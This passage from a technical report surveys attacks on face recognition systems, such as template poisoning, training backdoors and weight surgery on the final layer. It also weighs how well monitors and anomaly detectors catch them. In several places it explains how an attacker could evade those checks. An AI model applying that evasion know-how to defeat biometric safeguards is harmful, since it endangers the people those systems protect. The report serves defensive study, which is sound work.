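Neither change affects the embeddings or scores that a monitor reads, so the operator has to test the decision rule itself, for instance by regularly submitting fixed pairs of photographs with known scores. If the system matches a pair of strangers that scores 0.45, the threshold has fallen to 0.45 or lower. Random pairs are less useful because they can miss a smaller drop. In the example above, 1,000 pairs of strangers would produce at least one false match about 96% of the time at a threshold of 0.30, but only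 13% of the time at 0.40.

Operators can also sign the settings cryptographically, so that the software refuses an unapproved threshold. Both checks are ordinary security practice, but there seem to be no published measurements of how well they work in face recognition. An attacker who controls the comparison software could evade them by rejecting the test pairs as expected or by skipping the signature check.

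### Templates that update themselves

Faces age, so some systems update a person's template with new photographs they have accepted. This lets an attacker move the template without access to the database. The attacker submits an image that is close enough to the victim's template to match but lies in the direction of the attacker's face. The system accepts it and shifts the template slightly, so an image even closer to the attacker's face can match next.

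Suppose the attacker's face starts 90 degrees from the template and the threshold is 0.52, or about 59 degrees. Each update moves the template a tenth of the way to the new image. If every submitted image lies 50 degrees from the template in the direction of the attacker's face, each one moves the template by 5 degrees. After seven updates, the template is 55 degrees from the attacker's face, which now matches without any alteration. The victim's usual photograph is 35 degrees from the template and scores 0.82, so the victim can still log in.

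Lovisotto and colleagues (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, tested attacks of this kind in which the attacker knew little about the target model and had few chances to submit images. Against some of the matching methods they tried, a single poisoned image gave the attacker a success rate of over 40%.

Their countermeasure uses the angles between successive images. Genuine photographs vary in many directions as light, pose and expression change, while an attacker's images must keep moving the template in the same direction. On a single image, the check missed about 7% of poisoned images and rejected about 7% of legitimate updates. After two poisoned images, it detected more than 99% of attacks. The single-image error rates apply to the matching methods that fail after one image. Rejecting a legitimate update does little harm because the person can still log in with the old template.

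### Backdoors learned in training

Template poisoning affects one account. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in the model itself that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A backdoor may respond to anyone who wears the trigger or only to one particular person.

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, built backdoors of the narrower kind into FaceNet models. They chose an impostor and a victim at random, copied the impostor's training photographs, added a trigger to the copies and labelled them as the victim. The model learned to recognise the impostor as the victim, but only when the trigger was present. With a large checkerboard on the cheek as the trigger, the attack worked on an average of 98.7% of validation images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 84.4%, against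 about 86% for a model without a backdoor, and an operator without a clean copy to compare would be unlikely to notice the gap. With a small square in the middle of the face, the average success rate was only 39%, and it varied widely between models.

An attacker can also poison training data while leaving the labels correct. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) considers training photographs that carry a plausible trigger, such as a cosmetic change, under the right person's name, so a check for wrong labels would not find them. The liveness check is also vulnerable to poisoning. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), poisoned training data made a spoofing detector let specific attacks through.

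Some defences examine the model before anyone uses it. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched a compromised model for natural-looking triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The method's top five candidates included the true trigger in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### Comparing the model with a second one

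Unnervik and colleagues proposed a check that runs on every photograph. The system computes the embedding with two separate models, and a trigger that fools one model will probably not fool the other. To make the two embeddings comparable, a single linear layer translates one model's embedding *e* into the other model's space. The score is the cosine between the translation and the second model's own embedding *e′*:

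$$s=\cos(We+c,\;e')$$

The researchers fitted the matrix *W* and the vector *c* on unlabelled photographs of faces. About 13,000 were enough, and training took seconds. Two uncompromised models should roughly agree about any face. If a trigger makes one model produce the victim's embedding, the score drops and the system raises an alarm.

The tests covered 23 FaceNet models with the large trigger and six with the small one, in various pairings. The table shows the results at three settings. The averages give equal weight to each of the ten combinations of trigger and models.

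| False alarm rate on ordinary photographs | Average miss rate | Range of miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% | 14% to 91% |
| 1% | 22% | 0.6% to 49% |
| 5% | 4% | 0% to 13% |

An airport with 10,000 travellers a day would have about 100 false alarms a day at the middle setting and 500 at the loosest. The loosest setting also flagged 13% to 31% of images with a trigger when neither model had a backdoor, presumably because a pattern covering part of the face affects the two models differently.

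Detection depends heavily on the choice of second model. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method missed about 7% of triggered images on average when a backdoored FaceNet was paired with a clean FaceNet, but about 38% when it was paired with InsightFace, which has a different design. Similar models are easier to translate between, so smaller disagreements stand out. But they are also more likely to share training data, so one poisoned dataset could put the same backdoor into both. The method did work when both models had backdoors, as long as the backdoors differed.

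Unnervik and colleagues suggest that better backdoors would be easier to detect, because they would bring the embedding closer to the victim's and increase the disagreement between the two models. Some of the models they attacked produced poor embeddings even without a trigger. The check does not show which model has the backdoor, and it doubles the work of computing embeddings. All the triggers tested were digital.

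### Editing a finished model

An attacker who gains access to a trained model can edit it directly. Zehavi and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, introduced an attack called weight surgery, which changes only the last linear layer before the embedding. It requires a few photographs of the people concerned but no trigger. The attack can make two people match each other (merging) or stop a person from matching their own photographs (shattering).

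Linear algebra shows how such a small edit can be enough. Let *a* and *b* be the average embeddings of two people. The attacker can replace the layer's weights *W* with

$$W'=(I-uu^{\top})\,W,\qquad u=\frac{a-b}{\|a-b\|}$$

which removes the direction in which the two people differ. If their embeddings are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both become (0.5, 0.5, 0), and their similarity rises from 0 to 1. A third person at (0, 0, 1) is unaffected. For shattering, *u* is the direction of one person's own average embedding. Once that has gone, mostly the differences between the person's photographs remain, and these point in no consistent direction. Either edit removes only one of 512 dimensions, so everybody else's scores hardly change.

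Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP: Identifying Weight Surgery Attacks in Siamese Networks*, an unpublished draft, propose a detector that compares the final layer with an earlier one. Weight surgery leaves the earlier layers alone, so these still separate the two merged people. The detector measures the distance between two photographs at both layers. At each layer, it then estimates how likely the pair is to show different people:

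$$R=\frac{p_{\text{different}}}{p_{\text{same}}+p_{\text{different}}},\qquad \Delta=\left|R_{\text{final}}-R_{\text{earlier}}\right|$$

The two values of *p* come from normal curves that the researchers fitted to 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people. Δ is close to 0 when the layers agree and close to 1 when the earlier layer indicates two people but the final layer indicates one. The operator sets the alarm level using ordinary pairs and does not need a clean copy of the model.

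Khan and colleagues edited FaceNet 1,000 times to merge a pair of people and 1,000 times to shatter four people. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of shattered people. At a rate of 0.01%, it still caught 92.5% of merged pairs. Shattering is harder to detect because it moves photographs of the same person apart by widely varying amounts, leaving some pairs of photographs only slightly over the threshold.

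These rates are much better than those for model pairing, but the detector is designed for an easier case, in which the attacker edited one known layer. It may fail if the attacker changes earlier layers too. Khan and colleagues also found that merging two people who look alike is harder to detect, because the earlier layer's output gives weaker evidence that they are different. Lookalikes are an obvious choice for an attacker. Merging many people is risky for the attacker, since accuracy on unaffected pairs fell from 99.8% to 89.8% after 40 merges.

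A simpler check is to compare the model's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters it, with the developer's. If the two don't match, somebody has changed the model. Khan and colleagues point out several gaps. When another company adapts a public model and releases its own version, there is no earlier hash to compare it with, and adapting the final layer looks the same as weight surgery. An attacker can also make the edit during a routine update. A hash does not reveal which people the attacker targeted, and it does not detect a backdoor learned in training, because the developer computes the hash after training.

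An operator who only checked whether fixed test pairs still matched would miss most weight surgery, unless the pairs included the targeted people. Recording the exact embeddings of the test photographs should work better. Removing a direction changes nearly every embedding a little, even when no decision changes, so comparing new embeddings with the recorded ones would reveal the edit. Like a hash, this check works only if the operator recorded the embeddings before the attack and the model has had no legitimate update since.

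## Why is an attack hard to see in a single comparison?

An operator can check embeddings of its own test photographs against recorded ones, but it has no record of what the embedding of a visitor's new photograph should be. A monitor has only the photograph, the values the model computes from it, the stored templates and the scores, and a successful attack can leave many of these within the range that genuine users produce.

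### Ordinary scores

An impersonator needs a score at or above the threshold. Genuine users score there too, so a successful attack always has a score that a genuine user could have. The score can help a monitor only if attacks cluster in one part of that range. They may cluster just above the threshold, because many attacks stop soon after crossing it.

Suppose that genuine scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.10, that attack scores have mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.05, and that the threshold is 0.52. If the operator flags every score from 0.52 to 0.65, the monitor catches

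$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.65-0.60}{0.05}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.52-0.60}{0.05}\right)\approx 0.79$$

or 79% of attacks. It also flags

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.65-0.70}{0.10}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.52-0.70}{0.10}\right)\approx 0.27$$

or 27% of genuine users. A narrower range doesn't solve the problem. The most suspicious score is about 0.57, and even there the attack curve is only 3.9 times as high as the genuine curve. Whatever scores the operator flags, the share of attacks caught can therefore be at most 3.9 times the share of genuine users flagged. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would catch 4% of attacks at best.

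These distributions are assumptions, and the attacker can change one of them. A white-box attacker can keep raising the score past the threshold until it reaches a typical 0.70, and the faces that Kim and colleagues reconstructed sometimes scored higher than a second real photograph.

Attack scores and genuine scores overlap less when genuine comparisons vary less. *PROVES* (2021) describes a system that uses embeddings to check an edited image against its original. Harmless edits barely change the face's embedding, and black-box attacks produced clearly lower similarity scores than these edits did. White-box attacks were a bigger problem, and adversarial training against them raised the system's false positive rate from 0.1% to 7%. Face recognition compares photographs taken on different days, often years apart, so its genuine scores vary much more.

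A successful dodging attack gives two images of the same person a similarity score in the range expected for two different people. Deb, Liu and Jain (2020), in *FaceGuard*, tested six dodging attacks against ArcFace on about 485,000 genuine pairs from LFW, with the threshold set at 0.36 for a false match rate (FMR) of one in a thousand. Without an attack, 99.82% of the pairs matched. PGD reduced this to 4.91% and AdvFaces to 0.17%, while the weakest attack left 70.05% matching.

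However, a dodging attack can push a score below the normal range for strangers. The LowKey photographs described earlier averaged −0.58 against their originals when the face detectors matched. If strangers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.11, that is more than five standard deviations below the mean. A system that checks a claimed identity could flag such a score, although an attacker could avoid this by keeping the score near zero.

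### Genuine embeddings move too

A monitor could instead look for embeddings that lie unusually far from those of a person's other photographs. But pose, lighting, expression, age and anything covering the face also change a photograph. Kilany and Mahfouz point this out but don't measure the effects, which the earlier results suggest can be large. At a strict threshold, one modern model rejected about two thirds of genuine pairs of photographs taken at different ages, and random face paint lowered average accuracy by almost five points.

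The way a system prepares a photograph also affects its scores. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined four thresholds that researchers have copied from paper to paper since 2021. The thresholds are supposed to give an FMR of 1%, and roughly do so for faces that software has aligned and cropped. Resizing the whole photograph instead raised the FMR to between 2.3% and 5.4%, although nobody had attacked the images.

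Ordinary compression can resemble an attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors changed when images were cropped in three ways. Suspected attacks produced a characteristic pattern of changes. As a control, the researchers applied nine harmless alterations to 20 real images. The pattern for JPEG compression had a cosine similarity above 0.92 to the pattern for suspected attacks, which the researchers considered indistinguishable. Noise, blur and rotation scored below 0.90, only slightly lower than JPEG compression. The test was small and did not involve face recognition, but many photographs people upload to face recognition services are JPEG files.

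Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, distinguish accidental anomalies from those an attacker designs. They note that the boundary between normal and anomalous is hard to define inside a neural network, and that detection is even harder when attacks imitate normal data. An unusual comparison may come from an attack or from a traveller with a nine-year-old passport photograph. Massoli and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in earlier detectors for classifiers, whose confidence scores filter out both attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors.

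### No class to compare a new face with

Researchers originally designed many detectors for classifiers. If a classifier labels an image as a cat, a detector can check whether the network's internal values resemble those for other cat images. A face recognition system has no such class for people who were not in its training data, which makes face recognition an open-set problem.

An attack is hard to detect in a single comparison when the system has little or no reference data for the person. The detector that Massoli and colleagues built takes the network's internal values for a photograph at each of 16 layers and measures their distance from a representative point for each of 500 people, 8,000 distances in all. Massoli and colleagues trained and tested it on the same 500 people. A person who is not enrolled has no reference at all. A newly enrolled customer has no representative point,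 and one enrolment photograph is not enough to show how much that customer's values normally vary.

Deb and colleagues observed in 2020 that detectors for adversarial faces had worked only in tests with a small, fixed group of people. Kilany and Mahfouz later said the same in nearly the same words, citing the same three studies, so their survey adds no independent evidence. The claim is based on the design of those studies, and it does not show how much accuracy a detector would lose with new people.

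### Faces without added noise

A detector can look for the noise that an attack adds to a photograph, but some attacks add none. *Adv-Attribute* (2022) changes facial attributes through an image generator's latent code, and its altered faces have no noise pattern obvious to the eye, though fainter traces could remain. When an attack reconstructs a face from similarity scores, a neural network generates every pixel, so there is no original photograph to add noise to.

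Such a face may still carry other traces. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) argue that attacks made with a generator concentrate their changes around the eyes, nose and mouth, the areas recognition models rely on most. They expect small colour errors there. They also warn that two such attacks, Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN, get past detectors designed for gradient-based noise.

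### When "no match" is the usual answer

A watch-list search finds no match for nearly everybody. Suppose a station's cameras compare 20,000 people a day with a list of 1,000, at an FMR of one in a million. The 20 million comparisons produce about 20 false matches. If two people on the list pass through and the system recognises both, about 19,978 people go unmatched. If one of the two dodges recognition, about 19,979 do.

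The person has not claimed an identity, so the monitor cannot determine which of the 1,000 low scores should have been high. The same problem arises when an authority searches its database to stop people from obtaining a second driving licence under another name. The search returns no match for either an honest applicant or a successful dodger.

Operators also learn about some errors much more often than others. A genuine user whom the system rejects can complain immediately. The victim of an impersonation may not find out until money is missing, if at all. When the system fails to match someone on a watch list, that person is often the only one who could know, and has good reason to keep quiet. There seem to be no published measurements of how often operators discover such errors.

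This imbalance encourages operators to lower the threshold, because the complaints they receive are mostly about rejections. It also leaves them few confirmed attacks for training or testing a monitor, and Bulusu and colleagues note that some detection methods depend on labelled examples. If one in 100,000 accepted comparisons were an attack, staff checking at random would have to investigate about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, even if they recognised every attack they examined.

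### Disagreement between layers

An attack may still leave traces that the final score does not show. An attacker who optimises only the final embedding does not control the values in earlier layers, which may still reflect the original face. *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed comparing the values at each layer with their averages, on the assumption that distorted images would deviate from those averages.

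Massoli and colleagues measured how well their 8,000 distances separate attacks from genuine photographs. They reported the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random genuine photograph; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A targeted attack tries to make the system choose a particular person, while an untargeted one only has to make it choose somebody else.

| Attack | AUC, targeted | AUC, untargeted |
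|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| MI-FGSM, a variant that accumulates gradients from earlier steps | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.904 | 0.599 |
| Feature matching, limit 10 | 0.980 | 0.700 |

The feature-matching row shows the best result from several versions of the detector. Other versions scored between 0.47 and 0.61 on the untargeted attack, which is close to guessing. The trace seems weaker for attacks that change a photograph only as much as necessary, such as Carlini-Wagner and untargeted feature matching.

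However, the figure of 0.700 may be too pessimistic for real dodging. After the untargeted attack, only 12.5% of genuine pairs fell below the verification threshold, up from 4.1%, so most of these photographs would still have matched in a one-to-one check. To avoid a match, a photograph's embedding would have to move further, which might make the attack easier to detect. Disagreement between layers is therefore well established for targeted attacks on a fixed group of 500 people, but much less so for dodging or for new faces.

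An attack can also leave a related trace, a mismatch between the photograph and its embedding. *Towards Open-Set Identity Preserving Face Synthesis* (2018) used a generator to turn embeddings back into faces. When a photograph of the attacker has been altered to impersonate a victim, the face generated from its embedding shows the victim. The paper demonstrated this with two adversarial images for each of 3,000 pairs of different people. The method would probably work less well on a face already reconstructed from an embedding, because regenerating it from its embedding could produce much the same face.

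### Disagreement between models

If an attack fools one model but not another, comparing their decisions could reveal it. *Ulixes* (2020) found that dodging photographs made for one face model worked well against the same model trained on different data, but hardly at all against other models. A simple linear translation makes the embeddings of genuine faces similar enough to compare across models. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), searching one face model's embeddings with another's found the right person about 2% of the time without the translation and 97% of the time with it.

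Newer attacks such as *Adv-TGD* make disagreement between models a weaker warning sign, because when an attack transfers to the second model, both models give the same wrong answer. Tests by Unnervik and colleagues showed that comparing models can reveal backdoors. There seem to be no published tests of whether disagreement also reveals photographs altered to attack an unmodified face recognition model, so that use is only a proposal.

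### Sensitivity to cropping and blurring

An attack tuned to exact pixel positions may fail when those positions shift. Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the software's resampling grid by half an output pixel, without changing the photograph's crop or scale. The success rate of MI-FGSM dodging fell by up to 55.5 percentage points, while that of an attack with a smoother pattern fell by at most 3.5 points.

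The success rate can drop sharply even when scores change little, because a small shift can move many photographs across the threshold. The researchers also measured the change in cosine similarity when they replaced whole-image resizing with normal alignment and cropping. On FFHQ, the similarity between altered photographs and their originals rose by an average of 0.109 for MI-FGSM and 0.013 for the smoother pattern. In a separate set of MI-FGSM tests, the average shift was about 0.03 to 0.04. For DI-FGSM, which varies the scale at random while it builds the attack, the shift was no more than 0.011.

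An operator would need to know how much the scores of genuine pairs move under the same change before using such shifts as a warning sign. The size of the shift is also hard to predict. In one test by Croft and colleagues, the overlap between two face detectors' crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much an attack weakened.

Some attacks survive much stronger image changes. *AEGIS* (2025) adds a strong pattern to three-dimensional face avatars to stop them matching their owners, with changes limited to 0.2, or 51 levels out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1. It then tests the pattern against JPEG compression, blur, noise removal and AI face restoration. On average, only 0.44% of the avatars matched their owners again, and no single treatment raised the rate above 3.33%. Sensitivity to small image changes is an established sign of some noise-based attacks, but a photograph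 without that sensitivity may still be an attack.

### Length and image quality

An attacker who optimises the cosine does not control the embedding's length before scaling, so that length could fall outside the normal range, but there seem to be no published measurements of how attacks on face recognition change it. An attacker who knew that a monitor checked the length could add a term to the optimisation to keep it within that range.

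The known measurements of embedding length concern image quality. *AdaFace* (2022) found that length correlates with quality in models trained with a margin, and *MagFace* (2021) trained a model so that length would measure quality. *Quadric Hypersurface Intersection for Manifold Learning in Feature Space* (2021) tested length as one of several ways to find outliers, but the outliers were 235 photographs in which people could not recognise the face. In *FunFace* (2026), length rose with a photograph's usefulness for recognition among poor images but fell with it among good ones, so an unusual length would be hard to interpret even without an attack.

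An attack might also leave a score that is too high for the image's quality, since blurred or badly lit photographs normally score lower. *FaceQAN* (Babnik, Peer and Štruc, 2022) linked image quality to adversarial noise, but it used the noise to rate the quality of photographs. There seem to be no published tests of whether a mismatch between score and quality reveals an attack. The faces that Kim and colleagues reconstructed would be an obvious test case, because they are small and score very highly. They are still larger than the input size of many recognition models, though, so their size alone would not reveal them.

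## How do detectors look for anomalies inside the model?

Inconsistent layers, unstable scores and odd embedding lengths are only clues, and a detector has to turn them into a decision about each photograph. Most detectors compute one number, an anomaly score *a*(*x*), and raise an alarm when it exceeds a level κ. An operator can set that level using genuine photographs alone. For a false alarm rate of α, κ has to satisfy

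$$P\big(a(x)>\kappa \mid x\ \text{is genuine}\big)=\alpha$$

With 10,000 genuine photographs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator sorts the scores and puts κ just below the 100th highest. The operator cannot choose the miss rate, which depends on the attacks that arrive. Much of the research skips this step and either uses a default level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 or reports the AUC, which summarises performance across all levels.

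Detectors differ mainly in what they measure and in which examples they use to define normal. Some of the most accurate ones examine only the pixels and don't use the recognition model's internal values.

### Classifiers that examine the pixels

The simplest detector is a separate neural network that takes the photograph and outputs a score from 0 (genuine) to 1 (attacked). Developers train it on labeled examples of genuine photographs and photographs they have attacked themselves. The detector needs nothing from the recognition model, so an operator can place it in front of any system.

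Deb and colleagues retested a 2017 classifier of this kind, by Gong and colleagues, on photographs from LFW. When trained on all six dodging attacks in the test, it labelled an average of 97.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When trained on only the three gradient-based attacks, it scored 68.6% on AdvFaces and did no better than guessing on GFLM, which warps the face, or SemanticAdv, which edits facial attributes. The network had presumably learned the texture of gradient noise, which GFLM and SemanticAdv do not add.

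Large pretrained models offer a richer starting point. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, already represents ordinary photographs in detail. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, left CLIP unchanged and trained two small additions. The first, an adapter, adjusts the list of values *f* that CLIP computes for a photograph:

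$$f^{*}=\alpha A(f)+(1-\alpha)f$$

Here *A* is a two-layer network, and α sets the weight of its output relative to the original values. The second addition is a pair of learned phrases, one for clean images and one for attacked ones. The detector compares the photograph with both phrases and picks the better match. The researchers set the decision threshold using a held-out tenth of the data.

Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,999 genuine faces and 1,000 faces from each of eight gradient-based attacks. On 106,344 test images, its accuracy was about 99.9% for every attack. When they trained it on a single attack, its accuracy was at least 94.5% on each of the others. They describe the method as anomaly detection, but the detector is a classifier that learns from examples of attacked faces.

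The accuracy figures are a poor guide to false alarms, because most of the test images seem to have been attacks. The paper also gives a macro-F1 score of 99.51%, which weights the genuine and attack classes equally. That score is consistent with the accuracy only if one class made up about 7% of the test images, and the errors in the single-attack tests suggest that it was the genuine class. The accuracy was identical for seven of the eight attacks, so the errors probably came from genuine photographs that the tests shared. If so, the detector flagged nearly 2% of genuine photographs.

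The source of the images could also have made the task easier. The paper describes the genuine training faces as coming from CelebA and the attacked ones from CelebA-HQ, a reprocessed version of the same collection. If the two sets were processed differently, the detector could have learned that difference along with the noise.

In *Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2025) adapted DINOv2, another large pretrained vision model, to detect spoofing before recognition starts. They tested it partly on data from a 2025 challenge that combined physical and digital attacks. They aimed to separate live faces from photographs held up to a camera, so the work shows how developers can use such models but is not evidence about attacks on embeddings.

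### Learning from genuine faces only

Attack examples become outdated quickly. Wang and colleagues warned that some generator-based attacks get past noise detectors, and they trained their 2023 detector without any attack examples. It learns from genuine faces and from copies of them that software has degraded with artificial noise.

Two of the noise patterns imitate gradient-based attacks. One shifts every pixel in a random direction, and the other shifts small blocks of pixels together. A third imitates generator-based attacks by adding patches of smoothly changing colour in detailed areas such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The software limits the size of every change, as a real attacker would.

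Because a colour error near one eye may cover very little of the picture, the detector divides the image into a grid, scores each cell and uses the highest score:

$$a(x)=\max_{i,j}\ s_{ij}(x)$$

Suppose one cell in a grid of 49 scores 0.9 and the other 48 each score 0.05. The average is about 0.07, which would probably pass as genuine, but the maximum is 0.9.

Artificial noise cannot cover every attack, so the researchers also tightened the boundary around genuine faces. They fitted a normal distribution to the detector's values for genuine faces, drew artificial points from its low-probability outer region, and trained the detector to treat those points as abnormal. They tested the detector on LFW and CelebA-HQ with eight gradient-based attacks and two generator-based ones, and report that it generalised to attacks absent from its training. The method still depends on artificial noise that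 resembles real attacks. A face that software generates entirely from an embedding has no added pattern, and may not resemble any of the three types of artificial noise.

### Distances from an average face

Monitors of internal activations use the values that the recognition model computes on its way to the embedding. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami and colleagues built an early one for faces in 2018. They ran 40,000 photographs through VGG-Face, a recognition model with 20 intermediate layers, and averaged each value in each layer. The distance of a new photograph *I* from the average μᵢ at layer *i* is

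$$\Psi_i(I)=\sum_z\frac{|\phi_i(I)_z-\mu_{iz}|}{|\phi_i(I)_z|+|\mu_{iz}|}$$

where φᵢ(*I*) is the list of values at that layer and *z* runs through its entries. The division makes the differences relative. A value of 0.1 against an average of 0.3 adds 0.5 to the distance, as much as a value of 10 against an average of 30, so weak signals count as much as strong ones.

The 20 distances go to a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups. Goswami and colleagues trained it on 10,000 genuine and 10,000 distorted photographs. The distortions included grid lines, noise, and bands that covered the eyes or forehead. For each distortion, the monitor was correct for at least 99.7% of images in the PaSC test collection and 84% to 87% in the MEDS collection. The most informative layer alone gave an average accuracy of 95.8% on PaSC.

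Very bright or dark photographs caused false alarms, and MEDS contains more such photographs. The false alarms occur because the monitor uses one average for everybody, and a genuine face in unusual light can be as far from that average as an attack. However, using one average also means the monitor needs no earlier photographs of the person, so it works for strangers too.

### The detector of Massoli and colleagues

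Massoli and colleagues replaced the single average with reference points for individual people. Their detector records which people a photograph resembles at each stage of the network.

The recognition model has 16 blocks of layers. At the end of each block, the software averages the values over the whole picture, which leaves one vector per block. It then measures the distance from that vector to a representative of each of 500 people. The representative is either the centroid, which is the average of a person's vectors, or the medoid, which is the real vector closest to all the others. The researchers tried both, with straight-line and cosine distances. The result is a list of 16 × 500 = 8,000 numbers, which they call a trajectory:

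$$t(x)=\big[d\big(h_\ell(x),\,r_{\ell,p}\big)\big]_{\ell=1,\dots,16;\ p=1,\dots,500}$$

Here *h*_ℓ(*x*) is the photograph's vector after block ℓ, and *r*_{ℓ,p} is the representative of person *p* at the same block.

If Anna alters her photograph to match Bea, the values in the early blocks still depend mostly on what Anna's picture looks like, then swing towards Bea's representative somewhere in the later blocks. A genuine photograph of Bea should approach her representative more steadily, so the two trajectories differ even if they end in the same place.

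A small classifier turns the trajectory into a number between 0 and 1. One version, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), takes all 8,000 distances at once and passes them through 100 hidden units. The other, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the 16 blocks in order and keeps a running summary. For each person, the researchers used ten genuine photographs and another ten to attack. They trained both versions on attacks against a 500-person classifier.

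The version that best detected these attacks used the LSTM, medoids and cosine distances. It produced the AUCs given earlier for attacks on the classifier, including 0.99 for targeted MI-FGSM and 0.90 for targeted Carlini-Wagner. The design of the small classifier made a large difference. With the MLP instead of the LSTM, and the same medoids and distances, the AUC on Carlini-Wagner was only 0.67.

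The MI-FGSM figure may make the detector look better than it is, because stronger changes probably leave clearer traces. The pixel limits in the experiment ranged from about 8 to about 77 levels out of 255, while in the earlier tests by Yang and colleagues, one or two levels were usually enough to fool an undefended model.

An AUC also looks better than the detection rate an operator would get. If genuine and attack scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 catches about 72% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. One with an AUC of 0.90 catches about 30%, and one with an AUC of 0.70 catches 6%. Massoli and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold, and their scores may not be distributed this way.

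### A new attack, and why half of it escaped

The researchers then tested the same detectors on the feature-matching attack, which works on embeddings and was not used in training. The table gives the AUC when each pixel could change by at most 10 levels.

| Version of the detector | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, straight-line distance | 0.980 | 0.467 |
| LSTM, cosine distance | 0.978 | 0.573 |
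| LSTM, straight-line distance | 0.972 | 0.700 |
| MLP, cosine distance | 0.915 | 0.609 |

Detection of targeted attacks carried over well, which suggests that attacks on labels and attacks on embeddings disturb the inner layers in similar ways. Detection of untargeted attacks mostly did not carry over. The version that scored highest on targeted attacks did slightly worse than guessing on untargeted ones, so an operator who chose a detector by its score on targeted attacks could have no protection against untargeted ones.

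Massoli and colleagues explain this by distance. An untargeted attack stops as soon as the system picks anybody else, usually the nearest other person. The photograph's path through the model therefore hardly changes, which leaves a distance-based detector little to measure. Their verification results support this explanation. About 20% of the unaltered photographs already passed the match threshold against the wrong person that the untargeted attack later reached, compared with 4% for targeted attacks.

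The list of 500 people is also hard to extend. Each new customer would add 16 distances to the trajectory, and the operator would have to retrain the small classifier to accept the longer input. For a database of a million people, the trajectory would have 16 million entries. An operator could keep 500 fixed people as landmarks and measure everyone else against them, but the detector would then measure something different, because the person in the photograph would no longer have a representative.

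*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) removed a different requirement, the need for attack examples. Its method, U-CAN, leaves the target model unchanged and attaches a small network to each of several layers. Each network compresses the layer's values, scales the result to length 1 and learns a centre for each class, using the angular margin from ArcFace. Ordinary images then form tight clusters at each layer, and an altered image should fall outside them. An existing detection method combines the results from the layers and decides whether to raise an alarm. One such method compares the new image with stored genuine examples and flags it if few of them are as unusual.

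U-CAN outperformed earlier detectors that also train without examples of attacks, but these results don't show how well it would work on faces. Mizrahi and colleagues tested it on small pictures of everyday objects, on mammals and on six classes from ImageNet. All the test images belonged to classes that the networks it was attached to had learned, whereas a face recognition system constantly receives images of people who were not in its training data.

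### Comparing the probe with the reference

In one-to-one verification, the system already holds a photograph of the person whom the visitor claims to be. Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Anomaly Detection for Facial Images*, used this second image to define what is normal. Their detector subtracts the probe's embedding *B* from the reference embedding *A*:

$$\delta=A-B$$

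A normal difference is the kind that age, lighting and pose produce between two genuine photographs of the same person. The researchers trained several models on genuine pairs only. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, was the most accurate on average. It reconstructs unfamiliar differences less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score.

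The equal error rate, at which the false alarm rate and the miss rate are the same, was below 1% for swapped faces, 2.2% and 5.6% for morphed faces in two collections, 3.6% for makeup that imitates another person, and zero for silicone masks. For retouched portraits it was 18% and 24%, which is unsurprising because retouching makes a face more attractive without changing whose it is. The mask and makeup tests used few images.

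A detector with a low equal error rate can still flag many genuine pairs when it is set to miss very few attacks. When Ibsen and colleagues set the alarm threshold to miss only 1% of attacks, the share of genuine pairs flagged ranged from zero to 18% for swaps and morphs and exceeded 40% for retouching.

Some of the swaps may have been easy cases. In one test, the detector compared a picture of one person's head, with another person's face swapped in, to a photograph of the person whose head it was. An ordinary match threshold would probably reject many of those pairs without any detector, and the paper does not report how many attacks would have passed that threshold.

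Ibsen and colleagues did not test pixel perturbations, which could be difficult to detect from the difference between two embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, the length of the difference depends only on their cosine, so it adds no information to the similarity score. The difference has length 0.95 at a cosine of 0.55 and 0.77 at a cosine of 0.70. An attacker who raises the score to a typical genuine value therefore also gives the difference a typical length. Any new information has to come from the direction of the difference. An attack might shift the embedding in directions that age and lighting never do, but that would need testing.

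### Comparing an image with a changed copy

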